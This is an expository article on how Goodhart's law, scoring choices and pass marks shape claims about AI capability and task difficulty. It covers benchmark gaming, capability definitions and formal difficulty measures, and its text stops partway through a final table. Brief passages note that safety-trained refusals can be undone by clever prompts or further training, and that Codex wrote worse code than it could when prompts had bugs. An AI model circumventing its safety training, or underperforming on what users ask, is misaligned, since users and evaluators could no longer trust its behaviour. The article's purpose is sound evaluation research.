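# How performance targets and thresholds shape measures of AI capability and task difficulty

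## Goodhart's law and the parts of a capability score

A capability score is a number that summarizes how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs a type of task, such as answering exam questions or repairing faulty software. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers run many models through the same benchmark to compare them. They also use the results to rate the difficulty of the items, counting an item as hard if few models solve it. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and some company policies and laws impose duties when a model reaches a stated level of ability.

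A capability score depends on decisions made before the test: which items to include, what counts as a correct answer and, if the result is pass or fail, where to set the pass mark. Other reasonable decisions could give the same model a different score. A separate problem arises when developers use the score as a target. They choose training data, prompts and model versions that raise it, and the score can then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. This is commonly called Goodhart's law.

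### The observation of 1975 and its later wording

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, a British economist advising the Bank of England, gave a paper at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. The paper, which reappeared in a book as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), examines the troubles that followed a change in British monetary policy in 1971. Goodhart told the story behind the paper in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997).

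The Bank of England had asked Goodhart whether national income and interest rates could be used to predict how much money people and firms would hold. His 1970 estimates suggested a fairly stable relation, both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broad measure that adds interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure. It also used the finding as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relation meant that it could control the money supply through interest rates alone. The relation broke down after the limits were removed, and £M3 grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates implied.

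The relation for M1 held. Similar relations failed in most developed countries in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure almost always involved the central bank's preferred indicator. He made the point in what he later called a "jocular footnote". In the usual wording, repeated by Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control the economy. The version in the memoir omits "tend to". The looser wording fits the evidence better, because the relations did not fail in every developed country and the observation covers only the disturbed years from 1972 to 1974. Critics blamed the failure on lax policy, but Goodhart thought that the reform had led banks to compete for deposits by raising interest rates, which swelled £M3. On his account, the measure failed because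 banks wanted market share, without anybody trying to manipulate the indicator.

The version of the law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about national audits of teaching and research in British universities. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) gives it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accountability. Her version leaves out the statistical relation in Goodhart's original and makes the failure sound total and certain. In practice, a measure can lose only some of its usefulness. Formal work such as *On the strength of Goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) aims to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy still serves the goal from those where it does harm.

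### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant sorted these failures into four kinds, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) analyses them using simple models. A proxy M is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal G. Someone who cannot observe G keeps only candidates whose M is at least some cut-off c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection, or some other form of optimisation, weakens the link between M and G.

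Most of the benchmark cases below come from *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), an essay that argues that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith have a stake in showing that benchmarks fail, and they report other people's audits. The cases illustrate a mechanism but don't establish how common each one is.

In the **regressional** variant, M equals G plus random noise. A high M suggests a high G but also lucky noise, so G tends to be lower than M among the candidates that pass the cut-off. Suppose a laboratory saves twenty versions of a model during training, tests them all on one benchmark and releases the top scorer. Part of that version's lead is luck with the particular questions, so its score will probably drop on new ones, by an amount that depends on the noise and on how many versions were tested. Manheim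 and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact measure. It is also the mildest variant, because in their simple model the candidates that pass the cut-off still have a higher G on average than the rest.

In the **extremal** form, selection pushes M into a range where nobody had checked the old relation. The relation may have been an oversimplification that fitted well enough in the ordinary range, or it may actually change outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. The same can happen on a benchmark when one language model marks the answers of another. Landgrebe and Smith cite findings that such judges favour longer answers. In an ordinary sample, this bias does little damage if longer answers tend to be more complete. But a developer who trains a model hard against the judge will get answers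 of a length that was rare in that sample, where the extra words raise the mark without adding substance.

In the **causal** form, the person who relies on the measure does something that changes the relationship between M and G. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher drills pupils in test technique. Scores rise on two different tests, but a pupil's result on one then predicts the result on the other less well. In a cruder case, the teacher alters the grades, which changes M but not learning. Leaked test questions have much the same effect as altered grades. SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 programming problems from real issues on GitHub, a public site where programmers store and discuss code, and the correct repairs are public too. Landgrebe and Smith report that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found in February 2026 that leading models from several developers could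 reproduce some of the reference solutions without looking them up. A model that has memorised a repair gets the mark without using the skill being tested. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Manheim and Garrabrant include lack of foresight among the causes.

In the **adversarial** form, another party acts on the measure for its own aims. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith report that Singh and colleagues found some companies had privately entered many variants of a model and published only the best result. The arithmetic is the same as for the laboratory with twenty versions, but here the companies do the selecting, and readers of the ranking may not know how many variants were discarded. Manheim and Garrabrant argue more generally that adversaries work through the other three mechanisms.

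Incentives give parties a reason to game a measure they would otherwise have left alone. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, a developer's goal changes from G<sub>A</sub> to G<sub>A</sub> + M, where M is the measure, once a ranking brings customers. The developer then gains from raising M even where this does nothing for ability. Hennessy and Goodhart quantify the effect in a model of people who inflate the data from which an algorithm scores them. If the formula gives a characteristic the weight β, and inflating it by an amount a costs (c/2)a², a person gains βa − (c/2)a². The gain is greatest at a = β/c, which raises the predicted score by β²/c, so doubling the weight quadruples the inflation of the score. In this simple version everybody faces the same known costs and inflates by the same amount, so the statistician can subtract the excess and recover the true prediction. Readers of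 a benchmark seldom know what it cost each developer to raise its score, so this correction is harder for them to make.

### The parts of a score

Five choices stand behind a verdict such as "this model can repair software". Each one fixes something that the bare number leaves out.

The *test items and their distribution* determine what the score measures. SWE-bench takes its items from open-source Python projects, so a score on it is an average over problems from those projects, in whatever mix of easy and hard ones the builders collected. Reading it as a score for software engineering in general requires an argument that the items represent the wider field. Psychologists who design tests use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. A test can lack construct validity because it leaves out part of that ability, as when a programming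 test never asks for the design of a new system, or because it also measures a different ability, as when a mathematics test uses long word problems that depend on reading skill.

The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits. A model that can run its code and read the error messages is doing a different task from one that can't, so a score describes the model and harness together. Testers also vary in elicitation, the effort they put into getting a model's best performance through prompting, extra training or tools. A failure after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

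The *scoring rule* turns the output on each item into a number. Exact match gives no marks to an answer whose last digit is wrong, while a rule with partial credit might give it most of them. In SWE-bench, a repair counts if it passes the project's own automated tests, even if the maintainers would reject the code as clumsy. A sound repair scores zero when a test checks for something that isn't in the problem description.

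*Aggregation* combines the scores on individual items into one score. Testers usually take a plain average, but they may also average by topic, weight some items more heavily, or let a model try several times and count its best attempt. The method determines how much a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

The *required score*, written δ in formulas, is the threshold that turns a numerical score into a success or a failure. People usually choose it for reasons outside the test, such as the harm a mistake would do, and sometimes only because it is a round number.

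### Dependence on the target, and the Goodhart effect

Every one of these choices affects the result from the first run of the test, even if nobody has tried to raise the score. Two testers who use different items or different values of δ may report different abilities for the same model, including one that no developer tuned for the benchmark. A Goodhart effect also requires somebody to select or optimise by the score.

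Writers on benchmarks often confuse the effects of Goodhart's law with defects in the scoring rule. Landgrebe and Smith class leaked questions, selective publication and faulty tests as examples of Goodhart's law. The first two can fairly be classed that way, but a test that rejects correct repairs is a defect in the scoring rule, because it was faulty when it was written and would remain so even if every developer ignored the benchmark.

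A single comparison can contain both problems. Leading models scored roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the original SWE-bench that human reviewers had checked. SWE-bench Pro used code that was not publicly available, which should reduce the benefit of leaked answers, but its tasks were also longer and harder. Landgrebe and Smith concede that difficulty explains some of the gap, but the two percentages are not enough to work out how much. That would require testing models on new items of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, with the same harness and scoring rule. A larger drop in the score than chance could explain would then suggest a Goodhart effect. Even this comparison would miss some of the effect, because a model tuned to the style of the old questions keeps its advantage on new ones in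 the same style.

The remedies also differ. New or secret test items help guard against optimisation for the test, but they don't help a reader who objects to the pass mark. That reader needs to see the results under several pass marks.

### A pass mark of 60

Model A scores 62 and model B scores 58 on a hypothetical benchmark of 100 one-point questions. The tester has set the threshold δ at 60 and so reports that A can do the task and B cannot.

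The 100 questions are a sample of those the tester could have asked. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move with another sample. For a proportion p of correct answers to n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A has p = 0.62 and n = 100, so its standard error is 0.049, or about 5 points, and B's is practically the same. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 52 to 72 for A and 48 to 68 for B, and both ranges include the pass mark.

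If the true success rates are 62% for A and 58% for B, and a tester gives each model a separate new set of 100 questions, A will miss the mark about 30% of the time and B will reach it about 38% of the time. The tester will get both original verdicts again, "can" for A and "cannot" for B, in only about 43% of such repeats. The tester would need about 1,200 questions for each model to make the 4-point gap twice its standard error.

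Giving both models the same questions can make the comparison more precise, because they then share some of the luck in which questions are chosen. How much this helps depends on which questions only one model solved. In the best case for A, it solved every question that B solved and four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight, the same chance as four coins all landing the same way up.

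All of that is sampling error, which more questions would reduce, but they would not settle where the mark belongs. Both models count as able to do the task at δ = 55, and neither does at δ = 65. The method of aggregation matters just as much. Suppose 60 of the questions are algebra and 40 are geometry. A got 50 algebra and 12 geometry questions right, and B got 30 and 28. If the tester gives the two topics equal weight, A's score is the average of 83.3% and 30%, or 56.7%, and B's is the average of 50% and 70%, or 60%. B now passes and A fails, although neither model's answers have changed.

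## Conceptual analysis of what it means for a model to be able to do a task

Lowering the pass mark from 60 to 55 changes the tester's report about model B but not the model itself. Whether one of the two reports must be wrong depends on what an ability is, and in particular on whether B has or lacks it regardless of the mark. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, develop an account of ability for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They draw on a long philosophical debate about what people mean when they say that somebody "can" do something.

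### What the tester has to specify

Harding and Sharadin start from sentences of the form "model M is able to φ", where φ stands for a task such as adding two-digit numbers. To check such a sentence, someone must first decide what would count as doing the task. They call this decision an operationalisation construct, and it consists of queries, which are occasions for doing the task, and a success condition for each query. For addition, a query is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the model succeeds if it answers x + y. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A tester could hand him vases and compare his verdicts with the known answers, or could ask him to list the features that reveal a forgery. Kevin might do well on one test and badly on the other.

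A benchmark turns one such construct into a fixed list of queries and a way of adding up the successes. Harding and Sharadin deny that benchmarks can define an ability, because most abilities have no benchmark, and existing benchmarks usually differ from the tasks users care about. For example, a good test for a model that will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies contains many such reviews, but that test may suit other users poorly.

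The tester also has to define what counts as the model. At its core, a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Harding and Sharadin count only this function as the model. They treat the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking the next token, the wording of the prompt and any content filter as background conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin inspects his vases. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, though it affects whether the model counts as able to do a task. For example, if a perfect filter blocks all the abuse a model would write, the model can still write abuse, but the product that combines the model and the filter can't.

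### Competence and performance

The crudest test of whether a model can do a task is to give it one query under one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin imagine UNIFORM, a program that picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a correct answer to any question, so a single success is very weak evidence of ability. A single failure is also weak evidence of inability, since a person who can do a task may fail because they are distracted or the room is dark. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what a person does on a particular occasion, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work of 1965.

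*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that researchers who distinguish competence from performance in AI could look for a language model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to text, rather than in its answers to prompts. For example, a model can show that it follows the rule of subject-verb agreement by giving "the keys are" a higher probability than "the keys is". If a tester asks which of the two is grammatical, the model also has to produce an explicit judgement, and it may fail to do so correctly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every such failure as a lack of competence. A similar explanation fits the well-known failure of some language models to count the letters in "strawberry". These models receive tokens instead of letters,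 so the failure may come from how the word is presented to them rather than from an inability to count.

Differences in preparation also complicate comparisons between models and people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants may get instructions and practice trials before a test that models take without either.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that high accuracy on a test doesn't establish competence unless the testers have ruled out shallow shortcuts. Distinguishing competence from performance can also make claims about ability untestable, if testers may blame any failure on bad conditions. Such a claim is testable only if someone says in advance which conditions interfere with the ability and which belong to the task.

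### The orthodox analysis and its counterexamples

Harding and Sharadin think that most AI practitioners tacitly rely on a definition they call the orthodox analysis. Under this definition, a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the queries. The definition handles both problems above. UNIFORM doesn't qualify because it isn't reliable, and a model that fails with one prompt may still qualify with another.

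A model can succeed reliably by doing something other than the task. Kevin may have seen all of these vases before and memorised the labels. He may be sorting them by wear, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be more battered. Or he may be guessing and getting lucky. Harding and Sharadin cite similar cases in language models. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a set of premises entails a conclusion, but McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that simple shortcuts explained much of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples built to defeat these shortcuts. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, had memorised most of a dataset used for testing causal reasoning.

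A purely operational definition would count these cases as capabilities. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". Capability in this sense is easy to check, and the definition avoids speculation about what happens inside the model. But it also counts memorised answers as a capability, so success under the protocol is no reason to expect the same success on new questions.

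How much a shortcut matters also depends on the range of cases being considered. Harding and Sharadin would grant Kevin the ability if he had memorised every Ming vase. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a related point about BERT, whose failures on some datasets matter much more if the question is whether it understands language in general. Under the orthodox analysis, evaluators therefore have to choose a range of queries before they can ask how reliable the model is across it.

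### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin repair the orthodox analysis with an idea that goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1910, that anyone who would do something if they tried is able to do it. Because it is doubtful whether a language model can try to do anything, they replace trying with a condition on how the model's outputs are best explained. On their conditional analysis, a model is able to φ if there are background conditions in which, reliably across queries, its output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at φ. They use "trying" as shorthand for this condition and say that their analysis doesn't depend on the word.

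They propose a practical test of whether an output counts as an attempt at a task, based on changing the input. Suppose a user asks "What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer should change if the tester makes a change that matters to addition, such as replacing 23 with 24. It should stay at 57 if the change doesn't matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". If both hold, the output counts as an attempt at addition, even if the answer is wrong. For example, a model that answered 56 to both wordings, and 57 once 23 became 24, would be attempting addition incorrectly.

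Now suppose the prompt begins by telling the model to output 57 whatever the user asks. The answer is again correct, but it stays the same when 23 is replaced with 24, so it doesn't count as addition. In another version, the prompt tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and the number happens to be 57. The second half of the test exposes this coincidence, because replacing the symbol with "plus" will probably produce a different number. If the model chose evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of repeating 57 after one rewording, and a 1 in 121 chance of repeating it after each of two rewordings. The tester must decide how many rewordings are enough.

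Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. It can't distinguish between two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. In translation, almost any change to the wording changes the task. It is also unclear how much a tester must reword a question before a memorised answer is no longer a concern. They allow other tests, including ones that examine the model's internal computations. Tasks with few possible answers present another difficulty. Swapping one glowing film review for another changes the query, but "positive" remains the right answer, so the tester has to choose changes that alter the correct output.

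To evaluate a model, the tester applies this check to every output, discards those that don't count as attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest. A harder problem is that this rate can be much higher than the model's overall accuracy. Imagine 100 addition queries on which the model gives 55 correct answers that stay the same when the question is reworded, 5 wrong answers that also stay the same, and 40 wrong answers that change with the wording. The check discards those 40, so the model succeeds in 55 of 60 attempts, or 92%, although it answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Some of the 40 may well be clumsy attempts at addition, which the check would be wrong to discard. Harding and Sharadin say that the evidence is weaker when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, but they don't say how many attempts are enough or how high the success rate must be. They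 hold that the standard of reliability varies with the ability, and for hate speech, a single instance may be cause for concern.

Safety training is an awkward case for the definition. Developers often train a model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually leaves the ability intact and makes attempts rarer, since a little further training or a clever prompt brings the behaviour back. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt, it would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability, even though it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Their possible amendment requires that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the probability that the model produces a text that counts as the action. That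 probability may be tiny without being zero, so "available" needs a cut-off too.

The conditional analysis is useful despite these problems. It separates a model that refuses to write malware from one that writes malware that doesn't run, while a plain success rate would count both as failures. It also distinguishes two effects of prompting. A few worked examples can get the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step can raise its success rate when it makes the attempt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the definition when describing the purpose of capability tests.

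### How much elicitation to allow

The orthodox and conditional analyses both use the phrase "some set of background conditions", which leaves open how hard the tester must look for those conditions. An older definition, in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), addresses this more directly. The paper, by Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced Codex, a model that writes programs. The appendix defines a model as capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. A model counts as capable if somebody can get it to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning (further training) on far less data than the original training used, by editing the model directly, or by another technique that draws on what is already in the model. It also counts as capable if it can do some other task that requires this one.

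OpenAI wanted the definition to describe a model that gives users worse output than it could. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of, and the gap was larger in bigger models. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. To call this an alignment problem, meaning that the model's behaviour departs from what the user wants, the researchers needed a notion of capability distinct from the model's score.

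The definition limits fine-tuning data to a "much smaller quantity" but gives no figure. A model trained on a trillion tokens could be fine-tuned on ten million, which is only 0.001% of the original amount but about as much text as several dozen long books, plenty to teach a narrow skill from scratch. The other safeguard, that the technique should draw on latent abilities rather than add new ones, assumes the distinction that the definition was meant to supply. Since the Codex appendix lists only sufficient conditions, a model that fails all of them may still be capable.

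*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A model that performs a task after a short round of fine-tuning may therefore have the capability under the OpenAI definition but lack it under this one. Harding and Sharadin take a position between the two. They regard the fine-tuned model as a new model, but count success after very little training as indirect evidence about the old one. They also suggest using the computing power needed for fine-tuning as a proxy for how hard the ability is to elicit. This seems the most useful proposal, because a tester can report the amount used and let readers judge whether it was too much.

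Whether a model can do a task also depends on what help it gets during the test. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, defines three success rates for a model on a task. "Natural" capability is the rate without help, "intrinsic" capability is the rate when the tester supplies correct answers to the preliminary steps, and "resilience" is the rate when those supplied answers are false. A model that can't read a chart but reasons well about the numbers would have a low natural rate and a high intrinsic one, so whether it "can analyse charts" depends on which rate the speaker means.

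### Capability as a stable pattern

Some recent accounts define capability by regularity in behaviour, without reference to whether the model is trying. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) defines a capability as a model's stable pattern of behaviour under structured conditions. It groups test items into "capability slices". The items in a slice share the kind of information provided, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form of the answer. A slice can include items from several benchmarks. It is narrower than a benchmark, and results on it depend less on chance than the result on a single item.

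In one case from Li and colleagues, further training had cut a model's score on BBH, a benchmark of reasoning tasks, by 46.82%, to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then carried on writing. Li and colleagues traced this to a training setting that had stopped the model from learning when to end a text. They restored the setting without changing the training data, and the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the further training. The slices had pointed to a problem with the form of the answers, whereas the score alone had suggested a loss of reasoning. In another case the weakness was real. The model solved no problem from the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, even with 128 attempts at each. After training on examples chosen to target the operations it was weak at, it solved 26.67% of them with the same number of attempts.

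"Stable" still has to be defined with a number, and narrow slices make that number harder to justify. If a slice contains 20 items and the model solves 14, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a large change between two sets of items might be due to chance.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* defines a capability as present if the model's average performance, over both queries and prompts, is significantly above a chosen baseline and remains so under small changes of wording. Averaging over prompts makes this definition much stricter than the orthodox analysis. A model that succeeds on 95% of queries with one prompt and on 20% with each of four others averages 35%. With a baseline of 50%, it lacks the capability under this definition but has it under the orthodox analysis because of its best prompt. The stricter definition suits a product whose users will phrase their questions in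 many ways, but performance with the best prompt is a better guide to dangerous abilities, since an attacker can search for that prompt.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two cut-offs on the probability that a model solves a given problem. Success is practically impossible below the lower cut-off, which is just above zero, and reliable above the upper one, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. The upper cut-off can be anywhere above zero, up to certainty. The two cut-offs leave room for problems that the model solves only sometimes, and it would be misleading to say simply that the model "can" or "cannot" solve them.

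### Context, degree and curves

One could argue that none of this is surprising, because the meaning of "can" depends on context. Harding and Sharadin partly agree. They accept that a model that produces an answer by luck was in one sense able to produce it, but not in the sense that matters in an evaluation. They also accept that an ability can be tied to a particular setting. For example, if Kevin has memorised every vase an auctioneer sells, the auctioneer can sensibly employ him to spot forgeries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* adds that the same kind of result may carry different weight in healthcare and in entertainment recommendations.

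The reply explains how two testers can disagree about a model without either being mistaken. It still requires a threshold, which the context now has to supply. Hospitals and streaming services may read the same published verdict, but neither can tell from the word "can" whether the model is reliable enough for them. Even within one hospital, doctors may disagree about whether 95% is reliable enough.

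Others reply that ability comes in degrees, so the yes-or-no question is a bad one. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) notes that a single violation of the specification counts as a bug in traditional software, whereas engineers expect machine-learning models to make occasional mistakes. The paper therefore uses a model's failure rate to measure how far it has a capability. Its exploratory experiment used 100 models trained to judge the sentiment of product reviews, all about equally accurate on the kind of product they were trained on. In five of ten cases, scores on eight narrower skills, such as handling negation, provided information that overall accuracy missed and improved predictions of how the models would do on other products.

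Graded measures of ability are better than pass/fail judgments for comparing models, but they need a scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts success across tasks, with more of it always improving the outcome. This description provides a single scale if the tasks depend on one underlying property. But if model A is better at algebra and model B is better at geometry, they can't be ranked overall until someone decides how much each topic counts.

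The most developed version of this reply is to report a curve. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and engineers measure its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. Treating capabilities as dispositions also avoids an objection to the word "ability", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves for agents, attributing dispositions to mere objects instead. That objection isn't decisive, since people say that warm air is able to hold more moisture, and Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* offers an account of "can" that doesn't depend on agency.

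Voudouris and colleagues write the curve as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the task and properties θ of the system. For arithmetic, v is a correct final answer, and π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Researchers must define these features before the test, because the curve explains nothing if "hard" only means that models fail. Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as an illustration, without measurements, and concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes problems hard for language models.

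They also suggest summing up a curve by the largest number of steps at which the system keeps a "high success probability". Two invented models show how much depends on the meaning of "high":

| Steps in the problem | Model C succeeds | Model D succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 92% |
| 4 | 95% | 85% |
| 8 | 40% | 70% |
| 16 | 5% | 45% |

At a 90% success threshold, C manages four steps and D only two. At 50%, C still manages four, but D manages eight. The full table avoids this reversal and gives a buyer more information than either summary. It still depends on what counts as a correct answer and which features of the problem are varied, and another prompt or set of tools could produce a different table. Anyone deciding whether to release a model, or whether to trust it with eight-step problems, must still choose an acceptable success rate.

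## Formal definitions of task difficulty and their dependence on the required score

Formal theories of difficulty include the acceptable success rate in the definition, so a task has a separate difficulty for each required score. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives a definition meant to suit animals, people and machines, in which difficulty is the least amount of resources that any method needs to do the task well enough. More recent work on language models keeps this idea but counts only program length as a resource.

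### The cheapest acceptable method

Hernández-Orallo uses the word "policy" for any program that attempts a task. A policy π earns an average response R(π, μ) on a task μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester chooses a tolerance ε, and a policy is acceptable if

R(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε.

A tolerance of 0.2 therefore means a required score of 0.8. The difficulty of the task is the cost of the cheapest acceptable policy. In the simplest version, the cost is the policy's length L in bits. This ignores running time, so a task could count as easy because of a short program that would take centuries to finish. Another version adds the logarithm of S, the number of computing steps:

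difficulty = the smallest value of L + log<sub>2</sub> S among acceptable policies.

The logarithm comes from a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973, which tries programs from shortest to longest and gives each a limited time to run. The search tries about 2<sup>L</sup> programs before it finds a policy of L bits, so it takes roughly 2<sup>L</sup> × S steps, and the logarithm of that product is L + log<sub>2</sub> S. For a 20-bit policy that runs for 1,024 steps, the sum is 30, so the search takes about 2<sup>30</sup> steps, or about a billion.

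Hernández-Orallo holds that "difficulty does not make sense if we do not set a threshold or tolerance". For example, nobody can say how hard Pac-Man is without saying how many points the player has to score. He makes an exception for tasks where the only outcomes are success and failure, because the goal already sets the threshold. But a test usually averages over many such items, and the average can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the tester still has to set a tolerance.

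Hernández-Orallo's main example is judging which of two panels has fewer dots, a task psychologists have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals. In his version, each panel has between 1 and 16 dots of varying sizes. A program that counts the dots would be right every time. A program can also do well without counting, by picking random points on each panel and choosing the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. Its accuracy was 86.75% with 100 points per panel, 84.95% with 50, 74.6% with 10 and 57.5% with one.

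Many studies accept 80% as success. At that threshold, 50 points are enough, and the task is as hard as comparing how dark two panels are. If no errors are allowed, the program has to be right in every case, with small dots and large ones, which probably means counting. So the required score affects which ability the test measures, as well as how much of it a subject needs. An experimenter who wants to know whether an animal can count would learn little from a pass at 80%.

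The searcher also has to check that a policy is good enough, and Hernández-Orallo adds the cost of checking to a later version of the definition. If a policy's average response is r and its variance is σ², the searcher needs about

1.96²σ² / (r − (1 − ε))²

trials to tell with 95% confidence on which side of the required score it lies. At a required score of 80%, this gives about 97 trials for the 100-point program and 200 for the 50-point one. Dropping half as many points roughly halves the computing steps, but the searcher then needs twice as many trials, so there is almost no net saving. At a required score of 84%, the figures are about 580 and 5,400. A policy that scores exactly the required score would need infinitely many trials. The formula is an approximation that assumes independent, normally distributed results, but it explains why a small change in the required score can greatly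 alter the effort of finding a policy that meets it.

Difficulty also depends on whether the subject remembers earlier attempts. Suppose the task is to recite the same long text every time, and the tester reveals the text after each attempt. For a subject that remembers earlier attempts, "repeat what you saw last time" is a short and acceptable policy, but if the tester wipes the subject's memory after each attempt, the policy has to contain the text itself.

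Single items are harder to rate than whole tasks. On its own, the division 1252/626 is no harder than 6/3, because a program that always prints 2 solves both. Hernández-Orallo therefore rates an item relative to the whole task. He imagines gradually lowering the tolerance and noting which acceptable policy needs the fewest resources at each level. The item's difficulty is the smallest amount of resources needed by any of these policies that also solves the item. In the dots task, the policy that needs the fewest resources at very loose tolerances is to choose the left panel every time. That policy is right whenever the left panel has fewer dots, so all those items awkwardly count as trivially easy. He offers the definition as a starting point and suggests several variants.

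### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same idea to language models. It defines a task T as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S(x, y) that rates output y for input x. For school mathematics, the inputs and outputs are texts, p determines how often each kind of problem comes up, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score is the average of S over inputs drawn from p.

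The complexity of the task at a required score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T<sub>δ</sub>) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }.

With δ = 1 − ε, this definition matches the version of Hernández-Orallo's difficulty that ignores running time. Both extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Kolmogorov complexity covers the special case of a task with no input, one correct output and a required score of 1. The extension is needed because a machine-learning task has many possible inputs, and because 90% accuracy may require far less information than 100%.

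A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to understand English as well as do the mathematics. It could be much shorter if it could use a language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write C(T<sub>δ</sub> | θ) for the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ when it can read θ, the weights (learned numbers) of a model. The weights don't count towards the length. The difference C(T<sub>δ</sub>) − C(T<sub>δ</sub> | θ) is the information that the model contains about the task at that score. They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits can reach δ with the model's help, or C(T<sub>δ</sub> | θ) ≤ b.

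Complexity never falls as the required score rises, because a program that reaches 95% has also reached 90%. It stays the same if the shortest program for 90% also reaches 95%. Access to a model can't increase complexity, since a program can ignore the model. Task complexity, like Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable, so no procedure can work it out for every task and every required score. The length of any program that reaches the required score is an upper bound on the complexity, but a shorter program may exist.

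### How the required score can reverse an order of difficulty

Consider two tasks in which a program reads a string of zeros and ones and answers 0 or 1. In task A, the answer is 0 for 90% of the strings, and a complicated rule determines which strings make up the other 10%. In task B, known as parity, the answer is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones, as half of the strings do.

The Python instruction `return 0` has 8 characters, or 64 bits. It scores 90% on A and 50% on B. Parity takes 21 characters, or 168 bits: `return x.count('1')%2`. This is always right on B. Suppose that the rule for A takes 69 characters, or 552 bits, that no shorter program beats 90% on A, and that nothing shorter than the parity instruction beats 50% on B. Complexity then depends on the required score as follows:

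| Required score δ | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 64 bits | 64 bits |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 | 64 bits | 168 bits |
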